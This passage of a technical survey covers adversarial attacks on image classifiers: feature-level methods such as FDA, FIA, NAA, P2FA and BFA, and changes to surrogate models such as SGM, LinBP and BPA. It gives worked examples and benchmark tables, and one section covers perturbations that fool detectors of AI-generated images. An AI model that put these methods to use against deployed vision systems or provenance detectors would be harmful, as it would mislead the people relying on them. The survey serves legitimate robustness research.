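4. Add up the scores of all the layers and change the pixels, within the limit ε, to raise the total. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The mean is specific to each position, but the two norms in step 3 cover all positions in the layer.

For example, a layer with one position and four channels might have activations (4, 3, 1, 0) on the clean image. Their mean is 2, so the upper group is (4, 3), with norm 5, and the lower group is (1, 0), with norm 1. The score is log 1 − log 5 = −1.61. If the attack changes the activations to (2, 1, 3, 2), the mean is still 2, but the upper group's norm falls to √5 and the lower group's rises to √13, so the score rises to 0.48.

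The change in this example has a length of 4. Doubling every activation, to (8, 6, 2, 0), would move them farther, by 5.1, so an attack such as NRDM, which maximizes only distance, would score it higher. FDA's score would stay at −1.61, because the logarithms make it depend only on the ratio of the two norms. This also keeps layers with large activations from dominating the total.

Unlike NRDM's distance, FDA's score has a useful gradient at the clean image, so the attack needs no random start. But the score is more sensitive to some of the four channels than to others. At the clean values, it rises at a rate of 1 as the third activation grows, and falls at rates of 0.16 and 0.12 as the first and second grow. Its gradient with respect to the fourth activation is zero because that activation is zero. Such a channel contributes to the gradient only after changes aimed at other channels have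 raised its activation.

When Ganeshan and colleagues tested FDA on Inception-v3, it changed the label of every image with the mean but of only 95% with the median at each position. The likely reason is that many networks set negative values to zero, so the median is often zero and few or no activations lie below it. On PNASNet, a large network designed by automated search, the median did as well as the mean. Using one mean for the whole layer instead of one per position made almost no difference on either network.

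### Measuring more than a changed label

Ganeshan's group use the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. This measure counts every change equally. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "beagle" and ranks "foxhound" second. An attack that swaps the two counts as a success, although the network's answer is still nearly right. Another attack may make "teapot" the top label but leave "beagle" second, so a program that uses the top five labels would still have the correct one.

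The group therefore rank all the classes by the network's confidence, from 1 for the highest, before and after the attack, and report two averages over the misclassified images:

- **The old label's new rank** is the position to which the original prediction falls. A high value means that the attack removed the evidence for it.
- **The new label's old rank** is the position that the wrong label held on the clean image. A high value means that the attack produced an implausible answer.

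In the swap, both ranks are 2. In the teapot case, the old label's new rank is also 2, but the new label's old rank might be 900. FDA is designed to make both numbers large.

Adversarial examples often receive a wrong label that is close to the correct one, especially when they transfer between models. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) analysed 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between seven networks. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the top five predictions for the clean image. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and related animals, 84.6% received another label from the same group, which contains 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

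### White-box results

The table compares FDA with standard PGD, which raises the cross-entropy loss of the predicted class. Ganeshan's group ran both attacks for five steps with a perturbation limit of ε = 4/255, and computed both on the network under attack.

| Network | Fooling rate, PGD | Fooling rate, FDA | Old label's new rank, PGD | Old label's new rank, FDA | New label's old rank, PGD | New label's old rank, FDA |
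|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 308 | 455 | 57 | 433 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 247 | 380 | 21 | 413 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 525 | 669 | 62 | 550 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 314 | 488 | 75 | 493 |
| PNASNet | 92.6% | 99.0% | 336 | 512 | 124 | 474 |

PGD has the higher fooling rate on VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and FDA has the higher rate on the other three networks. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's lower rates on the deepest networks to vanishing gradients, since the gradient of the loss has to pass back through every layer. FDA's objective also includes the early layers, and gradients from those pass through only a few layers to reach the pixels. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. With ε = 8/255 and ten steps, PGD reaches 99.3% on PNASNet and FDA reaches 100%, so the difference mostly disappears.

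The ranks separate the attacks much more clearly. If an attack shuffled the 1,000 classes at random, both ranks would average about 500. FDA comes close to this average on most of the networks, so the clean image's ranking has little influence on the new one. PGD also pushes the old label far down, but usually replaces it with a class that was already fairly near the top.

A version of PGD that aims for the least likely class has the opposite weakness. At ε = 4/255, its new labels had ranked 314 to 600 on average before the attack, making them less plausible than FDA's on three of the five networks, but the old label fell only to a rank between 67 and 218. At ε = 8/255, its new labels were less plausible than FDA's on all five networks, but the old label fell to between 307 and 559, compared with 686 to 879 for FDA, which does well on both measures.

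A fall from rank 300 to rank 600 can be a negligible change in probability, because a confident network may give almost all the probability to a handful of classes. The averages also leave out images on which an attack failed to fool the network, so the averages for two attacks with different fooling rates cover different images.

FDA changed only 7% of the labels on Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, while PGD changed 20% with cross-entropy and 29% with a margin objective. These rates are all suspiciously low, since PGD was much more effective at the same limit in Mądry's own tests.

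### How far the features move

Ganeshan and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked features, which is 0 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The table gives the average distance in the last layer before the logits, at ε = 8/255 with ten steps.

| Network | PGD | PGD, least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
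| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| PNASNet | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

FDA moves the features furthest on every network, as expected, since it is the only attack here that optimises for this. But the margin is small on three networks, and with ε = 16/255 the least-likely version of PGD moves the features further than FDA does on Inception-ResNet-v2 and PNASNet. A loss-based attack evidently changes the last features too.

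*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports this with a different measurement. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. The original content could still be present among the added features, and neither cosine distance nor a feature count can show whether it is. A better test is to give the attacked images to a program that depends on that content.

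### Captioning and style transfer

Ganeshan's group chose Show and Tell, a program that writes a sentence describing a photograph. Its developers started with an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on captioning for two million steps. The attackers used only the original Inception-v3, not the captioner, to craft their attack. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares their wording with captions that people wrote for the same images. The organisers of a 2015 captioning contest ranked the teams by CIDEr, according to *Show and Tell* (2016).

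| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71.7 | 48.0 | 35.3 |
| PGD, least likely class | 80.4 | 47.1 | 23.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 63.2 | 49.2 | 38.3 |
| FDA | 16.3 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The captioner scored 103.2 without an attack and 2.8 when given white noise. At ε = 8/255, FDA reduced the score to little more than the noise score, while the loss-based attacks left almost half the original score. Even at ε = 4/255, FDA lowered the score more than any of the other attacks did at 16/255. These scores are the strongest evidence that loss-based attacks preserve usable content, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets a reconstructed image.

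When the attacker had full access to the captioner, FDA lowered its CIDEr score from 94.9 to 4.1. An attack designed specifically for captioning lowered the score to 10.8, but did slightly better than FDA on two simpler measures of shared wording. Unlike FDA, that attack can also make the captioner produce a caption the attacker chooses.

In style transfer, a program redraws the content of one picture in the style of another. The original method represents both content and style with activations from a trained classifier. PGD images worked as well as clean ones, but FDA images severely damaged the result. Later systems train a network to restyle a picture in a single pass. Such a network produces no class scores, so the usual loss can't be computed, but FDA can attack its internal layers directly. These results are shown only as example pictures and videos, in which fine detail and the edges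 of objects are damaged most.

### Transfer to another task

Ganeshan and colleagues call the captioning test "gray-box" because the attacker knows which network the developers started from but can't see the finished program. The attack transfers to another task here because the captioner and the surrogate share a backbone, the part of a network that turns pixels into features. Further training changed the captioner's backbone but didn't replace it, so corrupting the surrogate's features corrupts much the same features in the captioner. The attacker can't count on this with an unknown classifier, which may have a different design and weights learned from scratch.

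FDA has no clear advantage over MI-FGSM in transfer between classifiers. In the FDA paper's own test, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps, FDA perturbations made on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 56.6% of images and PNASNet on 44.1%, compared with 61% and 52% for MI-FGSM. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the two attacks performed about equally. FDA beat standard PGD in all four pairings, by 18 to 24 percentage points.

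Since 2019, developers have increasingly built applications on the same few vision models, which serve as shared backbones. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues attack such a model without knowing the task, by turning its output features away from those of the clean image. One perturbation can disrupt both classification and segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel. A perturbation made for one task does the most damage to that task but transfers poorly to others. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports similar damage to captioning, image retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation from attacks on the backbone alone.

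### Does a high activation support the prediction?

FDA treats channels with above-average activations as supporting the predicted class. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that some do not, but defend the rule as an approximation that works in practice. FDA ignores the weights in the layers above a channel, which determine the channel's effect, so a strong activation may be evidence for another class and a weak one may support the predicted class through a large positive weight.

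In the four-channel example, suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by a₁ − a₂ + a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the first three activations. On the clean image, the lead is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. FDA changes the activations to (2, 1, 3, 2), which raises the lead to 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 and makes the correct label more secure. The high fooling rates show that such changes seldom prevent misclassification when FDA attacks every layer of the network it was computed on.

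They may matter more in transfer, where the attacker has to disrupt features that the target model also uses. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that a split at the channel mean can't avoid features specific to the surrogate. FDA transferred weakly in their tests, although they applied it to a single middle layer instead of all layers.

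## How do attacks choose which features to disrupt?

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) weights each activation by its effect on the correct class's score, instead of splitting activations at the channel mean as FDA does. Wang and colleagues proposed FIA in 2021; they are a different group from the Wang and colleagues behind the 2026 benchmark. Most later attacks of this kind keep FIA's objective but compute the weights differently.

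The argument for weighting features is that training reinforces any signal that improves accuracy, so a classifier learns both features of the object itself, such as the shape of a dog's ears, and faint patterns that happen to help only that network. Other networks probably respond to the ears too, but not to the same faint patterns. NRDM rewards any change to a feature map, so it uses part of its pixel budget to disrupt patterns specific to the surrogate, which has no effect on the target model.

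### The steps of FIA

FIA works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and black out about 30% of the pixels in each, chosen at random.
2. Run each copy through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the activations of one middle layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the sum by its L2 norm. This gives one weight wⱼ for each activation.
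4. Starting from the clean image, take ten steps of MI-FGSM that lower

L(x′) = Σⱼ wⱼ · fⱼ(x′)

where fⱼ(x′) is the j-th activation for the altered image x′. The weights stay fixed during these steps.

An activation with a positive weight supports the correct class, so the attack lowers it. It raises activations with negative weights.

If the layer from the FDA example, with activations (4, 3, 1, 0), has weights (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4), FIA's loss on the clean image is 3.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0 = 3.7. Lowering the first activation by 2 reduces the loss to 1.9, while lowering the second by 2 reduces it only to 3.5. Both changes move the features equally far, so NRDM would score them the same. FDA's score would rise from −1.61 to −1.28 with the first change and to −1.42 with the second, a slight difference that arises only because the first activation is larger. Raising the fourth activation from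 0 to 2 reduces FIA's loss to 2.9, so this inactive channel is a better target than the second one.

The masks are meant to filter the gradient. Blacking out scattered pixels ruins fine detail but leaves shapes and general texture recognisable. Gradients that depend on the object should therefore be similar in all 30 copies, while those that depend on accidental detail should vary and partly cancel when averaged. If the accidental part were independent from copy to copy, it would shrink by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30) relative to the steady part.

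A feature that survives masking in the surrogate may still be absent from every other network, because averaging removes unstable features but not those specific to the surrogate. Only a transfer test can show whether the stable features are also shared.

Zhibo Wang's group compared three objectives to find out how much the averaging matters. One maximised the plain distance between the clean and altered features, another weighted the features by the raw gradient from the clean image, and the third used the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient was far more effective against every target model. Success rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 30. The attack worked best with 20% to 30% of pixels blacked out, or 10% against adversarially trained models. At 50%, the masks destroyed so much of the image that success fell sharply.

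FIA is also cheap. It needs 30 gradients for the weights and ten for the steps, compared with about 210 for variance tuning.

### How FIA differs from attacking the loss

A loss-based attack weights features too, although nobody chooses the weights. For the activations fⱼ of any middle layer that all the information passes through, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂J/∂fⱼ) · (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ)

so MI-FGSM pushes each activation in proportion to its current effect on the loss J. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, use this formula to compare the two attacks. MI-FGSM recomputes the weights ∂J/∂fⱼ at every step, and Zhu's group argue that they depend more and more on the surrogate as the attack proceeds. FIA avoids this by taking its weights from the clean image and freezing them.

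Using the logit in step 2 also helps because its gradient does not vanish when the network is confident, while the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly does. However, FIA uses only the correct class's logit. A channel that supports the correct class and its closest rival equally therefore gets a positive weight, even though lowering it does not reduce the correct class's lead over that rival.

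### FIA's own transfer tests

Zhibo Wang's group tested 1,000 ImageNet-type images, limiting the perturbation to ε = 16/255 and running each attack for ten steps. The table gives success rates for four pairs of surrogate and target models. "Patches and resizing" combines random resizing with a method that spreads each pixel's excess perturbation over its neighbours.

| Attack | Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | ResNet-152 → Inception-v3 | VGG-16 → Inception-v3 |
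|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6% | 38.6% | 57.2% | 80.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 64.6% | 47.6% | 80.3% | 87.2% |
| Patches and resizing | 70.5% | 57.7% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
| NRDM | 60.3% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| FDA | 42.4% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| FIA | 83.5% | 71.4% | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| FIA with patches and resizing | 87.8% | 82.4% | 90.3% | 97.6% |

FIA beats every other single method in all four pairs. It leads random resizing by 19 percentage points from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, but its lead is only five points from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, NRDM and FDA do worse than MI-FGSM, which doesn't use intermediate features.

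The figures for FDA probably understate it, because this version attacks only one layer. It succeeded on 81.3% of images on Inception-v3 itself, whereas the original succeeded on 99.8% with a perturbation limit a quarter as large. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that FDA did slightly better than FIA when perturbations were made on another 152-layer ResNet, fooling Inception-v4 on 84.1% of images against 81.6%. But when perturbations were made on Inception-v3, FDA was far behind, as in the earlier results, at 42.9% against 83.2%. FDA's crude split at the mean evidently works well enough on some surrogates and poorly on others. Against adversarially trained models, FIA clearly outperformed FDA with all four surrogates Zhang's group used.

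Zhibo Wang's group also chose FIA's layer by experiment, trying a few middle layers in each surrogate and keeping the one that gave the best results. An attacker who can't test on the target model or a similar one would have to guess which layer to use.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Zhang and colleagues objected that saturation can make the gradient a poor measure of a feature's importance. Suppose a channel's activation is 4, and the correct class's logit rises one for one with the activation up to an activation of 2, then stays flat. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the channel appears irrelevant, although the logit would be 2 points lower without it. The objection applies fully to the raw gradient of the clean image but less to FIA, because masking hides part of the object and may bring the activation back into the range where it affects the logit.

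Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) follows the network's response as the image brightens from black. Let αx be the image with every pixel value multiplied by α, so that α = 0 is a black image and α = 1 is the original. If F is the network's output for the correct class, the changes along this path add up to the total difference:

F(x) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα) dα

F depends on the pixels only through the activations yⱼ of the chosen layer. The chain rule therefore splits the total into one share per activation:

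Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (dyⱼ/dα) dα

The left factor measures how strongly the output depends on the activation, and the right factor measures how fast the activation grows as the image brightens. The shares add up to F(x) − F(0) at whichever layer the attacker chooses. F(0), the output for a black image, is close to zero, so the shares account for almost all of F(x). Neither FDA's groups nor FIA's weights have this property.

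Zhang and colleagues wrote the growth rate of each activation as a sum of its gradients over all the pixels. Computing these would take nearly a million gradients at every point on the path. They avoided the cost by assuming that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, and

Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ(x) − yⱼ(0)) · (average of ∂F/∂yⱼ along the path)

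The attack estimates the average from 30 darkened copies of the image, with one backward pass for each.

In the example, suppose the activation grows steadily from 0 to 4 as the image brightens. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which matches the channel's true contribution. Now suppose the activation grows only to 1 in the first half and then to 4 in the second. The gradient stays at 1 until the activation reaches 2, which happens two thirds of the way along. The average gradient is therefore 0.67, and the estimate rises to 2.67 although the true contribution is still 2.

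Zhang's group justified the assumption by saying that a network's early and late layers are independent. That is a weak argument, since both factors respond to the same change in the image. The full calculation also needs no extra gradients, because subtracting the feature maps at neighbouring points on the path gives the growth of every activation at once. Zhang's group thought the assumption might help transfer by ignoring how the surrogate's early and late layers interact, but they did not compare it with the full calculation.

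NAA is very close to FIA. The activations of the black image are constants, so minimising the sum of the shares means minimising a weighted sum of activations with fixed weights. NAA averages these weights over darkened copies of the image, where FIA uses masked ones. Zhang's group also tried weighting positive and negative shares differently, and using squares, logarithms and other functions to emphasise large or small shares, but the plain sum worked best.

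NAA beat FIA by an average of 2.9 percentage points over all pairs of different models with ordinary training, and by an average of 10.6 points on adversarially trained targets. Some of that larger lead may come from FIA's settings. Against one of these targets, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhang's group measured 50.5% for NAA and 36.1% for FIA, but Zhibo Wang's group had reported 43.9% for FIA with the lower masking rate they recommend for defended models. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different images.

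### Better masks, curved paths and moving weights

Random Patch Attack (RPA) keeps FIA's loss but masks patches of various sizes instead of scattered pixels. Masking scattered pixels leaves every part of an object visible, but a patch can hide an ear or a wheel, so the averaged gradient depends on several parts of the object.

NAA follows a straight path from a black image to the original. *DANAA* (2023) instead repeatedly updates a perturbation to create a non-linear path, and computes each activation's share along that path. It reports an average gain of 7.1% over the next best method, and of 7.3% over NAA when both also use input transformations.

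FIA computes its weights from the clean image, but the attack changes the image at every step. The feature-momentum attack (FMAA), from *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022), recomputes the weights at each step and adds them to a running total of earlier ones, much as MI-FGSM does with pixel gradients. In a test that computed perturbations on four surrogates at once, FMAA beat FIA by 3.6 to 10.7 percentage points on five adversarially trained models. If FMAA averages over 30 masked copies at each of ten steps, it needs about 300 gradients for the weights, ten times as many as FIA.

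The Black-box Feature-driven Attack (BFA) runs iterative FGSM on the surrogate and calculates its feature weights from the intermediate images. According to the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, BFA aims to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that matter to unseen models. The reasoning is presumably that iterative FGSM, which overfits to the surrogate, damages surrogate-specific features early, so features that still support the correct class in the intermediate images are more likely to be shared with other models. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat supporting and opposing features separately.

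Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that feature-level attacks transfer less well than they might because their many steps in pixel space are equivalent to a single step in feature space along the direction of importance. FIA's loss, for example, is a weighted sum of features with fixed weights, so it always tries to move the features in the same direction. In the four-channel example, FIA keeps pushing hardest on the first channel even if the network begins to rely on the second once the first has dropped.

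P2FA therefore changes the features directly, in several steps guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the changed features. Several steps can achieve more than a single step only if their directions differ, because steps in the same direction add up to one longer step. The search for pixels resembles Sabour's feature matching, except that the target features don't come from a real image, and no image within the limit ε may have exactly those features.

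Liu's group and Zhu's group thus draw opposite conclusions about freezing the weights. Freezing keeps the surrogate's peculiarities from affecting them later in the attack, but it also leaves them out of date.

### Attacking the attention map

Some attacks measure importance by region instead of by activation. The Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA) uses Grad-CAM, a method that combines a layer's channels, weighted by their gradients, into a heatmap of the areas that support a class. ATA adds a term to the loss that rewards differences between the heatmaps of the clean and altered images. This should shift the network's attention away from the object, and might do the same to other networks that attend to that object.

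The benchmark provides little evidence that this approach helps by itself. On the seven unseen models with ordinary training, ATA's success rates are within about two percentage points of iterative FGSM's. On ViT, the two attacks reach 7.6% and 7.5%. A heatmap records where the evidence is but merges all the channels at each position, so it doesn't show which features to change there. The Multi-Feature Attention Attack, which builds its guidance maps by passing gradients down through several layers, averages about 55%, far more than ATA.

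### Fooling detectors of AI-generated images

In November 2025, Zhu and Cao's group applied importance weighting to attacks on detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. Their attack, DuFIA, averages two sets of weights. One set comes from darkened copies of the image, as in NAA, and the other comes from a copy with frequency-domain noise, because generated images often differ from photographs in their frequency patterns.

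All perturbations were computed on one detector, UnivFD, with ε = 8/255. The table shows each detector's average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Detector | No attack | MI-FGSM | FIA | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (surrogate) | 80.2% | 21.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| DRCT | 76.7% | 51.7% | 40.4% | 37.6% |
| RINE | 86.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 37.7% |
| Cozzolino's detector | 67.7% | 50.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
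| Corvi's detector | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| Rajan's detector | 59.9% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that DuFIA consistently transfers best, and it does leave all five unseen detectors with the lowest accuracy. But its lead over MI-FGSM is large only on DRCT, and is between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points on the other four. Corvi's and Rajan's detectors were right only about 60% of the time before any attack, so there was little accuracy to remove.

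The comparison with FIA is also doubtful. On one set of generated images, Zhu's group tested DuFIA's loss with weights from the unaltered image only, and the accuracies on all six detectors match those they report for FIA to the last digit. They seem to have run FIA with raw gradients, without the averaging over masked copies that its inventors found essential. If so, the test also compares raw gradients with averaged ones. The detectors' average accuracy was 38.8% with raw gradients, 36.1% with darkened copies, and 34.4% with the two kinds of copies together. Averaging helped, but by much less than a "large margin".

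### Importance weighting on the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate for all of these attacks. The group and overall averages below are simple means of the individual success rates. For several attacks, they differ from the averages that Xiaosen Wang's group printed. For example, the printed average for FIA is 38.6%, but its 13 rates average 41.0%.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers | All 13 models and defences |
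|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| FIA | 98.0% | 59.1% | 24.7% | 41.0% |
| NAA | 84.7% | 52.8% | 31.2% | 40.6% |
| FMAA | 98.3% | 71.1% | 38.6% | 49.8% |
| DANAA | 96.8% | 79.6% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| RPA | 95.1% | 82.7% | 52.2% | 60.2% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 93.2% | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| BFA | 98.4% | 90.4% | 73.5% | 71.1% |

FIA does little better than MI-FGSM here. It gains 12 to 13 percentage points on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 but only three on Inception-v3, and it does slightly worse on two of the transformers, ViT and PiT. P2FA and BFA do much better than both. P2FA is stronger on convolutional networks and BFA on transformers. BFA fools the original ViT on 52.7% of images, compared with 43.7% for P2FA, but OPS does much better than either on that model.

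The ranking partly supports Liu's diagnosis. FMAA, which updates FIA's weights, beats FIA, and P2FA does much better than both. But RPA keeps the weights fixed and also beats FMAA, so the quality of the weights can matter more than updating them.

FIA does much worse in the benchmark than in its own paper. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Zhibo Wang's group fooled Inception-v3 on 85.3% of images and VGG-16 on 91.5%. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates are 40.2% and 71.2%. MI-FGSM also drops, from 57.2% to 37.4% on Inception-v3 and from 72.8% to 57.9% on VGG-16, so something in the benchmark's conditions makes transfer harder in general. The cause could be the smaller surrogate or the models' weights. Zhibo Wang's group used networks distributed for the TensorFlow software library, and a network of the same design trained by other people may be easier or harder to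 fool.

Details like these can change results substantially. The FMAA and FIA papers both ran MI-FGSM on the same four network designs together and tested it on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, but one reports a success rate of 84.9% and the other 71.0%.

The general difficulty doesn't explain all of FIA's decline on Inception-v3, where FIA loses 45 points and MI-FGSM loses 20. The choice of layer is a likely reason for the rest. Zhibo Wang's group had not picked a layer for ResNet-50 as a single surrogate, so the benchmark team had to choose one, and Huang's tests on ResNet-18 showed that being off by one block can weaken an attack considerably. NAA may also have been run with an unsuitable setting, since it fools ResNet-50 itself on only 84.7% of images, while Zhang's group reached at least 93% on each of their own four surrogates.

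BFA and P2FA do well on ResNet-50, so it can't be a bad surrogate for importance-weighted attacks in general. RPA's result suggests that the problem is FIA's masks. If the benchmark applies both attacks to the same layer, then hiding patches instead of scattered pixels accounts for a gain of 19 points, and the 30% masking rate that suited the TensorFlow networks may not suit this ResNet-50. Neither study varied the surrogate, the layer and the model weights one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

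## Which surrogate models give perturbations that transfer?

An attacker can keep the same attack, usually MI-FGSM or PGD, and change the surrogate instead. Some researchers alter only the backward pass, the computation that carries the gradient from the loss back to the pixels. Others retrain the surrogate, attack several networks at once, or look for a surrogate that resembles the target model.

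### Altering the backward pass

In a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

Here f is the residual module, a few convolutional layers, and the direct route around it is the skip connection. The derivative of one block is 1 + f′, so the gradient through three blocks contains the product

(1 + f₁′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₃′)

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each route the gradient can take through or around the three modules. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) in *Skip Connections Matter*. It multiplies every f′ by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the route around all three modules keeps its full weight, while the route through all three is scaled by 0.125. SGM doesn't change the forward pass and adds almost no computation.

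With Inception-v3 as the target and ε = 16/255, SGM raised the success rate of ten-step PGD from 22.8% to 36.7% on a ResNet-50 surrogate. On DenseNet-201, which has many more direct connections between layers, it raised the rate from 36.0% to 65.5%. Wu and colleagues concluded that more skip connections make perturbations more transferable, but their ResNet results support this only weakly. Without SGM, ResNets with 18 to 152 layers all had success rates between 22.8% and 26.6%. With SGM, the 34-layer network reached 43.4%, more than the 50-layer and 101-layer networks, although those two use a different kind of residual module.

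The gradient also has to pass through the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so a unit that is switched off passes no gradient back. If a unit's input is −0.1, the gradient doesn't account for it, even though a slight change to the image would switch it on. In another network, a unit with a similar role may already be on.

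Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, revisited Goodfellow's idea that transfer comes from the near-linearity of networks. They removed every ReLU from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. Iterative FGSM then transferred better, but the network became less accurate and one-step FGSM transferred worse. Their solution, linear backpropagation (LinBP), keeps the ReLUs in the forward pass and ignores them in the backward pass. With ε = 0.03, iterative FGSM fooled a wide ResNet on 64.3% of images when the perturbations were computed on the original VGG-19, 76.7% with the ReLUs removed and 91.6% with LinBP.

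In a residual block, ignoring the ReLUs enlarges the gradient through the residual module, whereas SGM reduces it. LinBP therefore scales that gradient back to its usual length. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 0.05, LinBP fooled five other networks on 75.5% of images on average, compared with 38.6% for iterative FGSM alone, 52.1% for SGM and 67.8% for the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA). Combining LinBP with SGM and ILA raised the average to 84.7%.

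These results support the linear explanation of transfer only indirectly. LinBP shows that a linear approximation of the surrogate's later layers gives a better attack direction than the true gradient does, but it does not make either the surrogate or the target model more linear.

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, tested whether blocking the gradient harms transfer. When they randomly set more of the gradient to zero between two stages of ResNet-50, success on other models fell. When they randomly replaced zeros in the ReLU's derivative with ones, success rose, and it was highest when they replaced all the zeros, as LinBP does. Max-pooling layers also block gradient because they keep only the largest value in each small window, so in a window of four values, three receive none. In these layers, replacing about 30% of the zeros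 worked best.

Their Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) replaces both derivatives with smoother ones. For the ReLU it uses

σ(z) · (1 + z · (1 − σ(z))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A unit with an input of −0.1 now passes back 45% of the gradient, and one with an input of −5 passes back almost none. For max-pooling, BPA uses softmax to divide the gradient among the values in a window. If the values are 2, 1, 0 and 0, ordinary backpropagation gives the whole gradient to the first, while softmax gives them shares of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. A temperature setting controls how evenly the gradient is divided.

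The next table shows how often each combination fooled Inception-v3, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Ordinary gradient | SGM | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.3% | 23.7% | 27.2% | 35.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% | 47.6% |
| Frequency-domain noise | 35.8% | 45.2% | 48.5% | 51.4% |
| Variance tuning | 42.7% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 55.0% |

BPA adds 21 percentage points to MI-FGSM but only 12 to variance tuning. BPA and variance tuning probably overlap, because variance tuning averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The noise switches different units on and off, so the average already includes some units that are off in the current image. The ordinary gradient, which Wang, Tong and He describe as imprecise, is exact for an infinitely small step on the surrogate but less useful for a perturbation of 16 brightness levels on another network.

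### Surrogates with a little robustness

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that very mild adversarial training makes a network a much better surrogate, even though such training is a defence. They attacked ResNet-50 networks that had been trained to resist perturbations up to various L2 limits. Each attack ran for 300 steps with ε = 16/255 and combined momentum, random transformations and a blurred gradient. The table gives targeted success rates, which are normally very low between networks of different kinds.

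| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with written descriptions, so it differs from the surrogate in both design and training. Springer and colleagues report that slightly robust surrogates also improved untargeted attacks on every convolutional network they tested.

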